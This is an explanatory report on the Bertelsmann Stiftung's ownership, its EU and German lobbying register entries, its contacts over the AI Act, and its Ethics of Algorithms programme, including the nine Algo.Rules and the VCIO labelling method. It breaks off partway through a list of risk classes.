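# The Bertelsmann Stiftung's EU lobbying registration and its work on algorithmic ethics and the AI Act

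## What is the Bertelsmann Stiftung, and what must it disclose about lobbying in Brussels?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a private German foundation based in Gütersloh, North Rhine-Westphalia. Reinhard Mohn, who turned his family's publishing house, Bertelsmann, into an international media group, established the foundation in 1977. It holds most of the group's capital and is funded by the dividends. Since the late 2010s it has also worked on the ethics and regulation of algorithms. It has an entry in the EU Transparency Register, the public database in which organisations that seek to influence the EU institutions describe themselves, their staff and their aims.

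The Bertelsmann Stiftung is, in German terms, an operating foundation, which means it designs and runs its own projects instead of giving grants to others. This matters for lobbying because its own employees plan the studies, publish them and take them to politicians, whereas a grant-making foundation pays other people to make an argument.

The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Annual Report 2025* lists 337 employees, 40 projects and preliminary spending of €76.2 million for the year. Of this, €42.9 million went directly into project work and €13.5 million to affiliated nonprofit bodies, including sister foundations in Washington and Barcelona. The rest paid for communications, administration and support services. The foundation has six programmes, covering education, democracy, digitalisation, Europe, health care and the economy, plus two centres for data management and sustainable communities. The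 programme that deals with algorithms and AI, "Digitalization and the Common Good", is the smallest, with spending of €1.8 million in 2025, about 4% of the project money. The foundation also has a liaison office in Brussels, on the Schuman roundabout next to the European Commission's headquarters.

### Who owns the company, and who votes

Almost all of the foundation's money comes from its indirect holdings in Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA, the parent company of the group. In 2025 these holdings provided €159.8 million of its €167.6 million income (95%). It spent less than half of its income that year and moved €55 million into a free reserve, which now stands at €775 million.

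The holding dates from 1993, when Mohn transferred 68.8% of the company's capital to the foundation as non-voting shares, according to Philea's *Bertelsmann Stiftung*, a member profile kept by the European association of foundations. Later percentages differ, partly because they count different things. The same profile gives a "current" share of 76.9%, but this figure is undated and refers to Bertelsmann AG, a legal form the company gave up in 2012. A better figure is the 80.9% of capital that Bertelsmann's annual reports from the early 2020s attribute to three foundations together (the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the Reinhard Mohn Stiftung and the BVG-Stiftung), with the remaining 19.1% attributed to the Mohn family.

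The foundation's stake in the company does not give it control, because a separate firm, Bertelsmann Verwaltungsgesellschaft mbH, casts the votes at the company's general meeting. Some of the people who supervise the foundation also have roles in that firm. Bodo Uebber, who chairs the foundation's Board of Trustees, is a shareholder of the voting firm and a member of the company's supervisory board. Christoph Mohn, the founder's son, is also a trustee and chairs both the company's supervisory board and the voting firm's shareholders' meeting. Liz Mohn, the founder's widow, is an honorary trustee, a shareholder of the voting firm and a member of the company's supervisory board. Brigitte Mohn, the founder's daughter, has chaired the foundation's Executive Board since August 2025.

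### The criticism, and the foundation's answer

The German journalist Thomas Schuler, author of the 2010 book *Bertelsmannrepublik Deutschland*, subtitled "a foundation makes politics", is the best-known critic of this arrangement. He objects that the foundation has the tax privileges of a charity and the reputation of a neutral adviser while its work also serves the company and the family behind it.

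The foundation depends on the company's profits, and people with duties to the company help supervise the foundation. The foundation also advises on subjects in which the Bertelsmann group has businesses, such as digital policy and education. These facts create a motive and an opportunity to favor the company, but they don't establish that anyone ever chose a project or changed a recommendation for the company's sake. Showing that would require examining the foundation's positions on particular laws.

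The Bertelsmann Stiftung calls itself "independent and politically nonpartisan" in its June 2026 brochure *Menschen bewegen. Zukunft gestalten*, a general self-description that does not directly rebut Schuler. According to the brochure, the foundation initiates its own projects, publishes the results and regards them as a contribution to public debate, in which "policy makers and society at large have the final say". Before a project starts, staff check its social benefit, relevance and transferability, carry out research and consult experts.

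This is a decent answer to anyone who suspects the foundation of working for a political party, but a weaker one to Schuler, who is worried about the company. The brochure's diagram of how projects come about includes the Board of Trustees in the decision stage, alongside the management team and the Executive Board. By mid-2026, only two of the board's eight ordinary members, Uebber and Christoph Mohn, had seats at the company, but one of the two is the board's chairman.

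### The AI Act, and what the company wants from it

AI law is a useful test of the criticism because the company has openly declared interests there. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached a political agreement on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force in August 2024.

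Bertelsmann SE lobbies under its own name. Its aims are on record in the German Lobby Register, the statutory register for lobbying the Bundestag and the federal government, which is separate from the EU one. The Deutscher Bundestag's entry *Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2026), as of 30 April 2026, lists 13 legislative matters. On the AI Act the company wants the secondary rules, and the simplification package that the Commission proposed in November 2025 (the Digital Omnibus), to take account of the media and creative industries. In practice that means three requests:

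- a high-risk category limited to applications that are risky in fact
- longer transition periods for high-risk systems
- a workable code of practice on labelling AI-generated content

The company sent a six-page statement on the subject to the German digital and economics ministries in March 2024, and a one-page paper to the digital ministry that April. It asks for clear supervisory structures and no national additions in the German law that implements the AI Act.

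On copyright, by contrast, the group asks for more protection. It wants "fair" copyright in the age of AI, protection for investment in content, and payment models that let rights holders earn money from that content. The group owns book publishers, broadcasters and a music company whose works AI developers would like to use, and it also runs businesses that use AI themselves, so it wants both payment for its works and light duties on its own use of AI. In the same entry, it seeks a narrower definition of personal data under EU data protection law and asks the EU to drop the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law.

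For 2024 the company declared lobbying costs of between €250,001 and €260,000 and 0.95 of a full-time post, shared among five named people. These figures understate the group's total lobbying in Berlin, because eight subsidiaries, including RTL Deutschland, the publisher Penguin Random House and the IT firm Arvato Systems, have their own entries. Bertelsmann SE also organises an informal business network on data policy, the Wirtschaftskoalition Daten & Digitales, which has a separate entry.

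### How the EU Transparency Register works

The Parliament and the Commission set up the EU register together in 2011 as a voluntary scheme. The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) sets out the present rules and brought in the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

Under the agreement, an interest representative is any person or organisation that carries out activities intended to influence EU policy, legislation or decisions, even without a profit motive or a client. Besides meetings with officials, these activities include taking part in consultations, organising campaigns, writing position papers, and "commissioning and carrying out research". Much of a think tank's ordinary work can therefore count as lobbying if it aims to influence the EU.

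The rules exempt answers to an EU institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise, as well as spontaneous or purely private meetings. A researcher who sends a Commission official an unrequested study with recommendations is lobbying, but if the official then asks for the figures behind it, the reply is exempt. *Lobbying in the EU* (2025), a review from the law faculty of the University of Barcelona, criticises the exemptions for spontaneous and private meetings as broad enough to let reluctant lobbyists avoid disclosure.

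An organisation registers by filling in an online form with its address, its goals and fields of interest, the person responsible for EU relations, its memberships and the EU proposals it tries to influence. It also estimates the staff time it spends on these activities in full-time equivalents (FTE). Each person involved counts as 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a full-time post, so ten people at 10% each make 1.0 FTE. There is no category below 10% for someone who spends only two days a year on EU lobbying.

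A joint secretariat of officials from the three institutions checks the form and activates the entry. In 2024 it checked 3,536 new applications and 4,441 existing registrations, according to *Transparency in European Public Affairs*, a presentation by three of these officials (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025). In 2020, under the older rules, only 43% of the registrants checked had supplied good-quality data. The secretariat asked another 30% for updates and removed the remaining 27%.

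Registrants still supply their own figures, and under the agreement they are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of those figures. Anyone can file a complaint within a year of an alleged breach. If the problem is mainly inaccurate or outdated information, the registrant can end the case by correcting it within 20 working days. In serious cases the secretariat can delete the entry, publish the measure and bar the organisation from registering again for up to two years. It cannot impose a fine, which the Barcelona review identifies as the main weakness because deletion is a penalty suited to a voluntary scheme.

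Whether the register is "mandatory" is a matter of definition. No law obliges a lobbyist to sign up. The institutions instead make registration a condition for certain kinds of access, which the agreement calls conditionality, and each institution sets its own conditions. As Navarro and colleagues described them in November 2025, they are strictest at the Commission:

| Institution | What an organisation cannot do without registering |
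|---|---|
| Commission | Meet commissioners, members of their cabinets (their personal staff) or managers; take certain seats in expert groups |
| Council | Meet the Secretary-General or directors-general of the Council's secretariat; attend its thematic briefings; speak at its public events |
| Parliament | Obtain access passes; speak at or co-host events on the premises; take part in members' informal groupings; meet managers in the administration |

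The large gap in the rules is at the Parliament, whose elected members amend and vote on laws like the AI Act. They are advised, but not required, to meet only registered organisations, although they must publish scheduled meetings with interest representatives on parliamentary business. Commission staff below management level are likewise strongly advised, but not required, to check whether a visitor is registered.

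Registration is in effect compulsory for an organisation that wants to talk to a commissioner. The Commission has published its high-level meetings since late 2014, and they appear in the registrant's profile. For most of that time, these were meetings with commissioners, cabinet members and directors-general. Since January 2025 the published data have also included meetings with other officials who have management functions, so a rise in an organisation's meetings after that date may only reflect the broader coverage.

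### What changed in September 2021

The change that matters most for the Bertelsmann Stiftung concerns money. On 20 September 2021 the secretariat introduced a new registration form, and existing registrants had until 19 March 2022 to adapt their entries. Until then a foundation, like a company, had to estimate what it spent each year on lobbying the EU. The new form sorts registrants by the kind of interest they represent:

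| Interest represented | Typical registrants | Main financial figure |
|---|---|---|
| Their own or their members' | Companies, trade associations | Yearly cost of lobbying the EU, within a bracket |
| Their clients' | Consultancies, law firms | Yearly lobbying revenue, by client |
| Non-commercial | NGOs, foundations, research institutes | Total yearly budget and main sources of funding |

Registrants in the last row must also name every contributor who supplies more than 10% of their budget, if the contribution exceeds €10,000, but they do not have to report lobbying costs. The agreement's examples of funding sources are EU funding, public financing, grants, donations and members' contributions. It does not mention dividends, an awkward omission for a foundation that draws 95% of its income from one company.

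Which row an organisation belongs in depends first on how it describes the interests it represents, though the secretariat can ask it to substantiate its entry. This is a formality for most charities, but when a foundation has a majority holding in a media group, calling it "non-commercial" presupposes an answer to Schuler's question of whether it represents commercial interests.

On their LobbyFacts database, the watchdog groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl warn that the change puts two different kinds of figures side by side in the register, which could confuse readers. They want every registrant to state its yearly lobbying spending.

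A foundation's total budget seems to be a poor measure of its lobbying. *EU-Lobbyreport 2024* (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024) lists the technology company Meta among the biggest lobbying spenders in Brussels, with €9 million a year. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's total expenditure is more than eight times as high, but that money also pays for nursery-school statistics, health projects in Germany and the upkeep of buildings in Gütersloh. The total does not show how much, if any, was spent on lobbying the EU. Staff time and published meetings are better measures for comparing a foundation with a company, because the rules for those are the same for both.

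## What does the foundation declare about its EU lobbying, and what do the figures show?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung first registered in the EU Transparency Register on 20 April 2011 (entry number 13571025706-27). LobbyFacts keeps a copy of the entry as it stood on 24 April 2024, six weeks after the European Parliament voted for the AI Act. Web searches turn up no later version, but the foundation may have changed its entry since.

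### Staff, subjects and passes

In April 2024 the foundation declared 11 people who lobby the EU institutions. One spends 25% of a full-time post on it and the other ten spend 10% each, which adds up to 1.25 FTE. This total is imprecise because 10% is the smallest share the form allows. In a year of about 220 working days, 10% is 22 days, so someone who visits the Commission twice a year also counts for 22 days. According to a note in the entry, staff from the foundation's projects have occasional contact with the EU institutions, so some of the ten may well spend far less than 22 days a year on lobbying.

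AI is one of eight subjects that the foundation names as targets, along with EU enlargement, citizen participation, trade, neighbourhood policy, employment and social policy, economic and monetary union, and the future of democracy. The entry doesn't break down the 1.25 posts by subject, but an even split would leave AI with about 34 working days a year. The entry lists the topic only as "artificial intelligence" and doesn't mention the AI Act or any other proposal.

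None of the 11 had a pass to the European Parliament in April 2024. LobbyFacts lists eight earlier passes, held by four people between 2012 and 2021. The last one expired on 16 January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Nobody at the foundation therefore had standing access while the Parliament was working on the Act, though a lobbyist without a pass can still enter as a member's guest.

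The foundation declares no seats in Commission expert groups. It belongs to the European Alliance for Apprenticeships and lists seven memberships that it considers relevant to the register, including the Brussels think tanks CEPS and European Policy Centre. Parts of this list seem out of date. It includes the European Foundation Centre, which merged into Philea at the end of 2021, and the European Internet Forum, which the foundation's German entry had dropped by December 2023. The EU entry also gives the Gütersloh headquarters as the address of the "EU office" and omits the liaison office in Brussels.

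### The "budget" is income

The entry gives no lobbying cost, because the foundation states that it does not represent commercial interests and so falls under the 2021 exemption. Web searches did not find its cost estimates from earlier years.

The entry does give a "total organisational budget" of €158,669,800 for 2022. This is the amount the foundation received, though most readers would take it for the amount spent. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Annual Report 2022* (2023) gives the same figure, €158,669.8 thousand, as total income for the year and puts total spending at €70.8 million. The report also refers to a "71-million-euro annual budget". Ranking organisations by the register's budget field will therefore make the foundation look more than twice as big as it was.

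The budget in the EU entry is plainly the 2022 figure, although a remark in the entry gives the financial year as 2023. The remark may be true of the staff numbers.

The register entry also doesn't show that a media company provides almost all of the foundation's income. The foundation lists its main type of funding as "other" and declares no major contributions. Its published annual report, however, shows that €157.0 million of its 2022 income, or 99%, came from its indirect holdings in the Bertelsmann group. The entry may well comply with the register's rules.

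### Thirty-nine meetings

The list of high-level Commission meetings is the most useful part of the LobbyFacts copy because the data come from the Commission and not from the foundation. It contains 39 meetings between February 2015 and December 2023:

| Year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 11 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

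The true number of meetings is probably a little lower. The 4 March 2015 presentation of a study on monetary union appears three times. Two listings name the same official from the same cabinet, and the third seems to concern the same event in the same hotel. Some other "meetings" were public events, such as a keynote speech that Frans Timmermans, then the Commission's first vice-president, gave at a conference in June 2015.

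Four of the 39 name AI as a subject:

| Date and place | Commission side | Published subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2017, Davos | Andrus Ansip, vice-president for the digital single market, with a member of his cabinet | Privacy, artificial intelligence |
| 6 February 2019, Brussels | A member of the cabinet of Elżbieta Bieńkowska, the internal market commissioner | Artificial intelligence |
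| 6 February 2019, Brussels | A member of Ansip's cabinet | Artificial intelligence, transparency of algorithms, fight against disinformation |
| 11 December 2023, Brussels | Werner Stengg, of the cabinet of Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager | AI Act |

Only the last of these names a law, the AI Act. Stengg met the foundation on Monday 11 December 2023, after negotiators for the Parliament and the member states had settled the main bargains in a political agreement on the night of Friday 8 December. Officials still had to finish the legal text, and the Commission had years of work ahead on guidelines and secondary rules, so there was something left to discuss. The list does not show what they discussed at the meeting, or who attended for the foundation.

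No listed meeting mentions AI between February 2019 and that Monday, almost five years in which the Commission designed and proposed the AI Act and the Parliament and the governments negotiated it. The foundation did have access to the Commission during the negotiations. From May 2021 onwards it had eight listed meetings, three of them with Věra Jourová, the vice-president for values and transparency. Five of the eight dealt with democracy or citizen participation, one with the energy market and one with the rule of law. The other was the meeting with Stengg. If high-level meetings reflect what the foundation wanted from the Commission in those years, it cared much more about citizens' panels than about AI.

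The subject lines are only a rough guide to what was discussed, because they are a few words long and sometimes vague. AI could have come up in either of two 2017 meetings with Commissioner Günther Oettinger, for example, which are listed as "Europathemen" (European topics) and current aspects of European policy.

### Contacts that the list omits

The bigger problem is that the list covers only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general. Officials several levels below them draft laws like the AI Act, which was drafted in DG Connect, the Commission's digital department.

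During the negotiations, the only way to find out about these officials' meetings with lobbyists was to request the documents, which was slow. On 25 May 2023, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory requested the records of all meetings and correspondence on the AI Act since January between outside organisations and three DG Connect units. The legal time limit was 15 working days. *Meetings on the AI Act* (Vranken, 2023), the published record of the exchange, shows that the Commission extended the deadline, missed it, left reminders unanswered and then extended it again after a formal appeal. The Commission sent the first documents more than five months after the request, when the negotiations were nearly over. The request covered every outside organisation, so the exchange is evidence about how the Commission handles such requests, not about the Bertelsmann Stiftung.

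Wider publication rules in January 2025 raised the number of officials covered from about 400 to around 1,500, according to Euronews (2025). The rules came too late to cover the AI Act negotiations, and the LobbyFacts copy of the foundation's entry dates from before the rules changed.

The list also contains nothing on the Council or the Parliament. Members of the Parliament publish their meetings separately. According to the European Parliament, this duty began in July 2019 and reached its present scope in November 2023. Until that expansion, it applied only to members with a leading role on a file, such as the rapporteurs who steer a law through committee. A member without such a role who discussed the AI Act with the foundation in 2022 would therefore have had no duty to declare it. Web searches returned no declared meeting with the foundation, but this is weak evidence because a general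 search can easily miss an entry in a database of many thousands.

### The German entry is more detailed

The foundation is also in the German Lobby Register, where charities still have to declare what they spend on lobbying. The figures below come from the versions of its entry, titled *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* ("detailed view of the register entry"), that the Bundestag published in July 2022, December 2023, August 2024, July 2025 and August 2026.

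| Financial year | Declared spending (thousand euros) | Staff | People named | Legislative projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 150–160 | 61–70 people | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 100–110 | 61–70 people | 73 | – |
| 2023 | 160–170 | 0.90 FTE | 82 | 4 |
| 2024 | 170–180 | 0.81 FTE | 80 | 10 |
| 2025 | 220–230 | 1.10 FTE | 96 | 15 |

The foundation's declared spending more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. It is now close to that of the company, Bertelsmann SE, which declared €260,001–270,000 for 2025 in its own Bundestag entry, although several of the company's subsidiaries report separately.

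The growth in legislative projects is harder to interpret because the foundation leaves old ones on the list. One of the 15 is a child benefit reform that the foundation itself says will no longer happen. Most of the rest concern training, pensions, health care and children. Two health laws involve digital technology, but none of the 15 is about AI.

The German register does have a place for EU legislation. The company has listed the AI Act there as a project of its own since June 2024, as the Deutscher Bundestag's *AI Act* (2026) records. The foundation has also named AI staff in the register. Its entries for 2021 and 2022 list Ralph Müller-Eiselt, Lajla Fetic and Julia Gundlach, all of whom worked on algorithms and AI, among the people who lobby directly. The foundation either did little in Berlin to influence particular AI laws or regarded what it did as research and public debate, and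 the entries are compatible with both explanations.

The German entry has other details that the EU one lacks. It names every lobbyist, while the LobbyFacts copy of the EU entry omits even the person responsible for EU relations, on data protection grounds. It also shows that five of the people named in 2026 have a current or recent post in a federal ministry or with a member of the Bundestag. It is little more informative about funding. The foundation again gives its main source as "other". It names the King Baudouin Foundation, a Belgian charity that gave between €40,001 and €50,000 in 2025, but not the Bertelsmann group, the source of nearly all its income.

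Both registers rely on what registrants enter, and LobbyFacts warns that the data may not have been independently verified. From July to December 2022, the German entry wrongly described the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, as a foundation under public law. The same version gave 61 to 70 lobbying staff but listed 45 names. In the 2026 version, Brigitte Mohn appears twice, so the 96 names belong to 95 people. These discrepancies don't look like concealment, but they are a reason not to put much weight on small changes from year to year.

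### What the EU lobbying might cost

The foundation declares both the cost and staffing of its lobbying in Germany, but only the staffing in the EU, so its EU cost can be estimated from the German figures. In 2023 it declared between €160,001 and €170,000 for 0.90 full-time equivalents (FTE) in Germany, or about €178,000 to €189,000 per full-time post. At that rate, the 1.25 FTE in its EU entry would cost roughly €222,000 to €236,000 a year.

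This is an illustration. The foundation has never declared such a sum, and there are good reasons to distrust it.

The ratio changes from year to year. The 2024 figures would give about €262,000 to €278,000 per post, even though the declared German staff time fell that year. The ratio varies far more between organisations. Figures in the Deutscher Bundestag's register give about €147,000 per post for LobbyControl in its 2026 entry and about €436,000 for EUTOP, a commercial lobbying firm. Applied to 1.25 posts, these ratios give totals from €180,000 to almost €550,000. Office rents, salaries and events may also cost more or less in Brussels than in Berlin.

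A more serious objection is that most of the 1.25 FTE in the EU entry could be an effect of rounding up. The German entry for 2023 lists 0.90 FTE across 82 people, or about two and a half days a year each, and the EU form can't record so little time per person. If the 11 people in the EU entry spent only as much time on Brussels as the average person in the German entry spent on Berlin, their total would be about 0.12 FTE and the cost about €22,000. That is probably too low, since the foundation presumably chose these 11 because they deal with the EU more than their colleagues do.

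Even the higher estimates are small by Brussels standards. LobbyControl's *Report Lobby League 2026* (2026) counts 173 companies and industry associations that each declare spending at least €1 million a year on EU lobbying, for a total of €381.75 million.

### Do studies and events count?

The estimate depends on the assumption that 1.25 FTE covers all of the foundation's EU lobbying. For a think tank this is doubtful, because the EU rules count research as lobbying when the aim is to influence EU policy. The foundation seems to accept that rule in principle, since its entry lists studies, policy briefs and books under "communication activities", then conferences, panel discussions and expert workshops, and finally one-to-one talks with representatives of the EU institutions.

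The 1.25 posts seem too few to cover all of that. In 2022 the foundation had 322 employees, ran 45 projects and held 220 events, and a single policy study can occupy a researcher for months. The 1.25 figure makes more sense as an estimate of the time people spend talking to officials and politicians. The German figures support this reading. In 2023 the Bertelsmann Stiftung spent €38.7 million directly on its programmes and declared lobbying costs in Germany of less than half a percent of that amount, so it can't have counted much of its research as lobbying.

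This narrow reading is partly defensible, because the foundation publishes its studies for everyone, many of them address German schools or town councils, and a researcher doesn't become a lobbyist because a minister reads the findings. But companies also pay for studies to persuade lawmakers, and Katzemich and colleagues count commissioned studies as something lobbying money buys. If such a study counts when a technology company pays for it, it should also count when a foundation pays for it and takes it to the Commission with a list of requested amendments. This argument doesn't extend to a general book on algorithms and society.

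The choice has a large effect on the total. The two programmes closest to the EU and to AI, "Europe's Future" and "Digitalization and the Common Good", spent €4.2 million and €1.6 million in 2022. Much of their work had nothing to do with EU legislation, so counting all €5.8 million as EU lobbying would clearly overstate it. That sum is about 25 times the estimate based on staff time and well above the €1 million threshold in LobbyControl's ranking. If only a tenth of the spending was meant to influence the EU institutions, the total would be €580,000, still more than twice the estimate.

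## What did the Ethics of Algorithms programme produce, and how do the Algo.Rules work?

The Bertelsmann Stiftung ran its "Ethics of Algorithms" programme from 2017 to 2022. The programme dealt with algorithmic decision-making (ADM) systems, which consist of software and the procedures around it that make or prepare decisions about people, whether or not the software learns from data. When the German research and innovation centre DWIH New York profiled the programme, it had four researchers, led by Carla Hustedt. They aimed to inform the public about algorithms, give the debate a factual structure, and develop and test solutions.

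The team supported some uses of algorithms. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Using algorithms to optimize the allocation of daycare slots* (2021) recommends software for assigning places, which German towns often do by hand, on the grounds that using the same criteria for all daycare centres makes decisions easier to check. Julia Gundlach, by then the programme's co-lead, added that software alone can't solve a complex social problem.

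In September 2022 the foundation replaced the programme with reframe[Tech], a project with a larger team. Its two priorities were reducing the risks of algorithms and using them more for the common good. One of its first plans was to campaign for a public register of the AI systems that German authorities use. The work is now part of the foundation's smallest programme, "Digitalization and the Common Good".

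### Surveys and case collections

Much of the early work was research. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* ("what Germany knows and thinks about algorithms"; Fischer and Petersen, 2018) reports on 1,221 face-to-face interviews that the Allensbach polling institute held in January 2018. While 72% of respondents had heard the word "algorithm", only 10% said they knew fairly precisely how algorithms work. When asked whether algorithmic decisions bring more opportunities or more risks, 18% chose opportunities, 36% risks, and 46% were undecided. Respondents had more definite views on particular uses, with 49% wanting no algorithm involved in preselecting job applicants and 73% favouring a ban on decisions that algorithms make alone.

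An experiment within the survey suggests that these opinions were not very firm. Interviewers asked half the sample how much algorithms would affect their lives in ten years, and 48% expected a strong or very strong effect. The other half first saw a list of 16 existing uses, and 61% of them gave that answer.

*What Europe Knows and Thinks About Algorithms* (Grzymek and Puntschuh 2019) reports on an online survey of 10,960 people aged up to 65 in all 28 countries then in the EU, conducted in September and October 2018. In the survey, 46% saw more benefits than problems in algorithmic decisions, and 20% saw more problems than benefits. These results do not necessarily mean that Europeans were more positive than Germans, because the German survey used different wording and methods.

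In the same survey, 48% of respondents did not know what an algorithm is, and 74% wanted stricter controls on the use of algorithms. At least 22% must therefore have wanted stricter controls without knowing what an algorithm is. That instinct is reasonable, but it is weak evidence for any particular law. Grzymek and Puntschuh nevertheless conclude that the EU should take an active role in regulation.

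According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung, the share of people in Germany who had heard of algorithms had risen to 81% by the 2022 follow-up. The share who accepted wholly or partly automated facial recognition in public spaces also rose, from 36% in 2018 to 51%. More than 40% still had no clear view on whether the technology would do society more good or harm.

The foundation also worked with AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decisions, on two *Automating Society* reports. The first, in 2019, surveyed automated decision-making systems in the EU. The second presents over 100 cases from 16 European countries, according to a later Bertelsmann Stiftung (2021) study of media coverage. In its project news, the foundation reported a "vast increase" in such systems and said that transparency, oversight and competence were still lacking. The cases are good evidence that governments and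 companies use these systems in many fields, but a poor measure of how fast the systems are spreading, because researchers may simply have got better at finding them.

### From a programmers' oath to nine rules

The Algo.Rules began as a plan for a code of ethics for programmers, comparable to the Hippocratic Oath for doctors. *Quality Criteria for Algorithmic Processes* (Rohde 2018), one of two preparatory studies, compared three existing sets of principles to find criteria suited to German-speaking countries. The principles came from the FAT/ML research conference, the Future of Life Institute and the US policy council of the computing society ACM.

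In *Developing a Professional Ethics for Algorithmists*, Filipović, Koska and Paganini (2018) asked what makes a professional code binding, meaning that people in the profession recognise it and act on it. The study covers medicine, social work, journalism, public relations, advertising and engineering, and derives ten success factors, including professional training, institutions and sanctions.

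The comparison with doctors is flawed because anyone can write software, while a doctor needs a licence and can lose it. Programmers also control only part of the result. Hustedt pointed out that errors and bias can enter through the data, the system's goals and the way people interpret its output, as well as through the code. The team therefore dropped the oath and addressed everyone who significantly influences a system.

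The Bertelsmann Stiftung wrote the Algo.Rules with iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank, through expert workshops, telephone consultations and a public online survey. The foundation counts 400 participants. *Why an AI needs rules* (2021), an article from the insurance group ERGO, gives about 500, which may include people who joined later. These figures don't measure how much the participants changed the rules.

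### What the rules require

The current text, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Algo.Rules* (2019), dates from March 2019 and fits on a few pages:

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Strengthen competency | Those who develop, run or decide on a system understand how it works and what effects it may have |
| 2. Define responsibilities | A person or organisation answers for the effects and cannot shift this onto the software, its users or the people affected |
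| 3. Document goals and anticipated impact | The organisation records its aims, data and models, and assesses the impact before use, including the risk of discrimination |
| 4. Guarantee security | Testers check the system and its data against attack and manipulation, before and during use |
| 5. Provide labeling | People can tell that a decision or prediction comes from an algorithm |
| 6. Ensure intelligibility | The organisation explains the data, the model and the effects in plain terms, and checks whether a simpler system would do |
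| 7. Safeguard manageability | People can oversee and change the system throughout its life; if they can't, nobody should use it |
| 8. Monitor impact | The organisation regularly checks the results against its aims and the law, and outside bodies can audit the system |
| 9. Establish complaint mechanisms | Those affected can get an explanation of a decision and file a complaint |

The Algo.Rules are meant for researchers, people who collect and label data, managers, programmers, testers, user interface designers and employees who use a system's results in their daily work, among others. They cover both machine learning and software that follows fixed instructions, but only where a system has a significant effect on society or on individual lives. For example, they apply to a system that helps diagnose diseases but not to a spellchecker. The greater a system's possible effect, the more carefully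 its makers should follow the rules.

The foundation calls the rules "formal criteria" and says they contain no moral norms. Rule 3, for example, makes an organisation write down its aims but does not specify which aims are acceptable.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications a year, 1,200 from men and 800 from women. It buys software, trained on the company's past hiring decisions, that scores each applicant. Recruiters read only the 200 highest-scoring applications.

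The company first has to decide whether the rules apply. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Praxisleitfaden zu den Algo.Rules*, a guide for developers and their managers, has a checklist for this. It covers how severe the harm could be, how many people are affected, and whether they can avoid the decision or get it corrected. The rules clearly apply here, because someone can lose a job over a low score, no human reads the other 1,800 applications, and an applicant can escape the software only by not applying.

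Much of the work comes before the software goes into use. Under rule 3 the company writes down that it wants the people who will do the job best, and should then notice that its data instead show whom its managers used to hire. If they rarely hired women, the software may have learned to mark women down. Rule 1 calls for recruiters who know enough to see this problem. Under rule 2 the company might make its head of personnel responsible, and that person then can't blame the software or the recruiter who followed its ranking. Rule 4 means testing whether applicants can raise their scores by hiding keywords in a CV, and rule 6 means checking whether a simple points scheme would work about as well. The company can easily meet rule 5 with a sentence in the job advertisement.

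Rule 8 requires regular checks once the system is running. Recruiters could read a random sample of the low-scoring applications to see whether the software is missing good candidates. Rule 7 requires that staff can change the scoring or switch it off, and rule 9 requires that rejected applicants can find out what lowered their score and object.

Now suppose a check finds 144 men and 56 women in the top 200, which is 12% of the men who applied and 7% of the women. If the company considers this a negative impact, rule 8 requires it to find the cause and adapt the system. The Algo.Rules make the gap much harder to overlook, but they don't specify how large a gap is acceptable, or whether to compare all applicants or only those with similar qualifications. The company has to decide both within the limits of discrimination law.

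### Turning a value into a grade

In its next project, the foundation tried to make such principles measurable. It worked with VDE, a German association of electrical engineers that also sets technical standards, and with researchers from several universities and institutes. The project produced the AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020), which drew heavily on the Algo.Rules.

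The method is called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general aim, such as transparency, and criteria define what fulfils or violates it. Since people usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, the method uses questions, called indicators, to assess it. Observables are the possible answers to those questions, ranked from best to worst.

People have to make a judgement at every step, because no criterion follows logically from a value. The group uses a lake as an example. Everyone may agree on "water quality", but people who drink the water want a low phosphate level, while the fish need a higher one. Measuring phosphate exactly does not determine whose needs matter more.

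For transparency the group proposes three criteria: disclosure of where the data come from, disclosure of the properties of the model, and accessibility. Below them are twelve indicators, including these:

| Indicator | Best answer | Intermediate answers | Worst answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the origin of the data documented? | Full logging of all data, with version control | Logging through an intermediary, such as the data supplier | No logging |
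| Is the model the simplest and most intelligible one, given efficiency and accuracy? | Yes, after an evaluation | No, but the developer has published an evaluation | No evaluation |
| Who can get information about the data and the model? | Everyone | Those directly affected; or only intermediaries such as regulators and courts | Nobody |

Each value then gets a letter on a label modelled on the EU's energy label, with A as the best of five to seven grades. The other five values are accountability, privacy, justice, reliability and environmental sustainability.

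If the maker of the applicant software logs all data and has chosen the simplest adequate model, but gives information about the data only to regulators and courts, its three answers might earn A, A and C, though the group does not fix which answer earns which letter. Averaging them, as with school marks, would give about a B. The group prefers minimum requirements, under which every indicator must reach the level for a grade, so the system gets a C for transparency. It reasons that one good indicator can't make up for a bad one, because checking a system for bias is worthless if nobody then corrects the bias. The drawback is that a maker stuck at C because of one indicator gains nothing by improving another from B to A. The suggested remedy is a plus sign for extra effort.

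The letter describes the system, not whether its use is acceptable, which depends on the risk. For this the group borrows a matrix from the computer scientists Tobias Krafft and Katharina Zweig. One axis is the intensity of the potential harm. The other is how much people depend on the decision, meaning how far a human controls it and whether they can switch to another provider or get a decision corrected. The matrix yields five classes:

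- **Class 0:** no rating needed. The group expects most AI systems to fall here.
- **Class 1:** outsiders can test the system by its inputs and outputs, and the operator explains its role in the decision.
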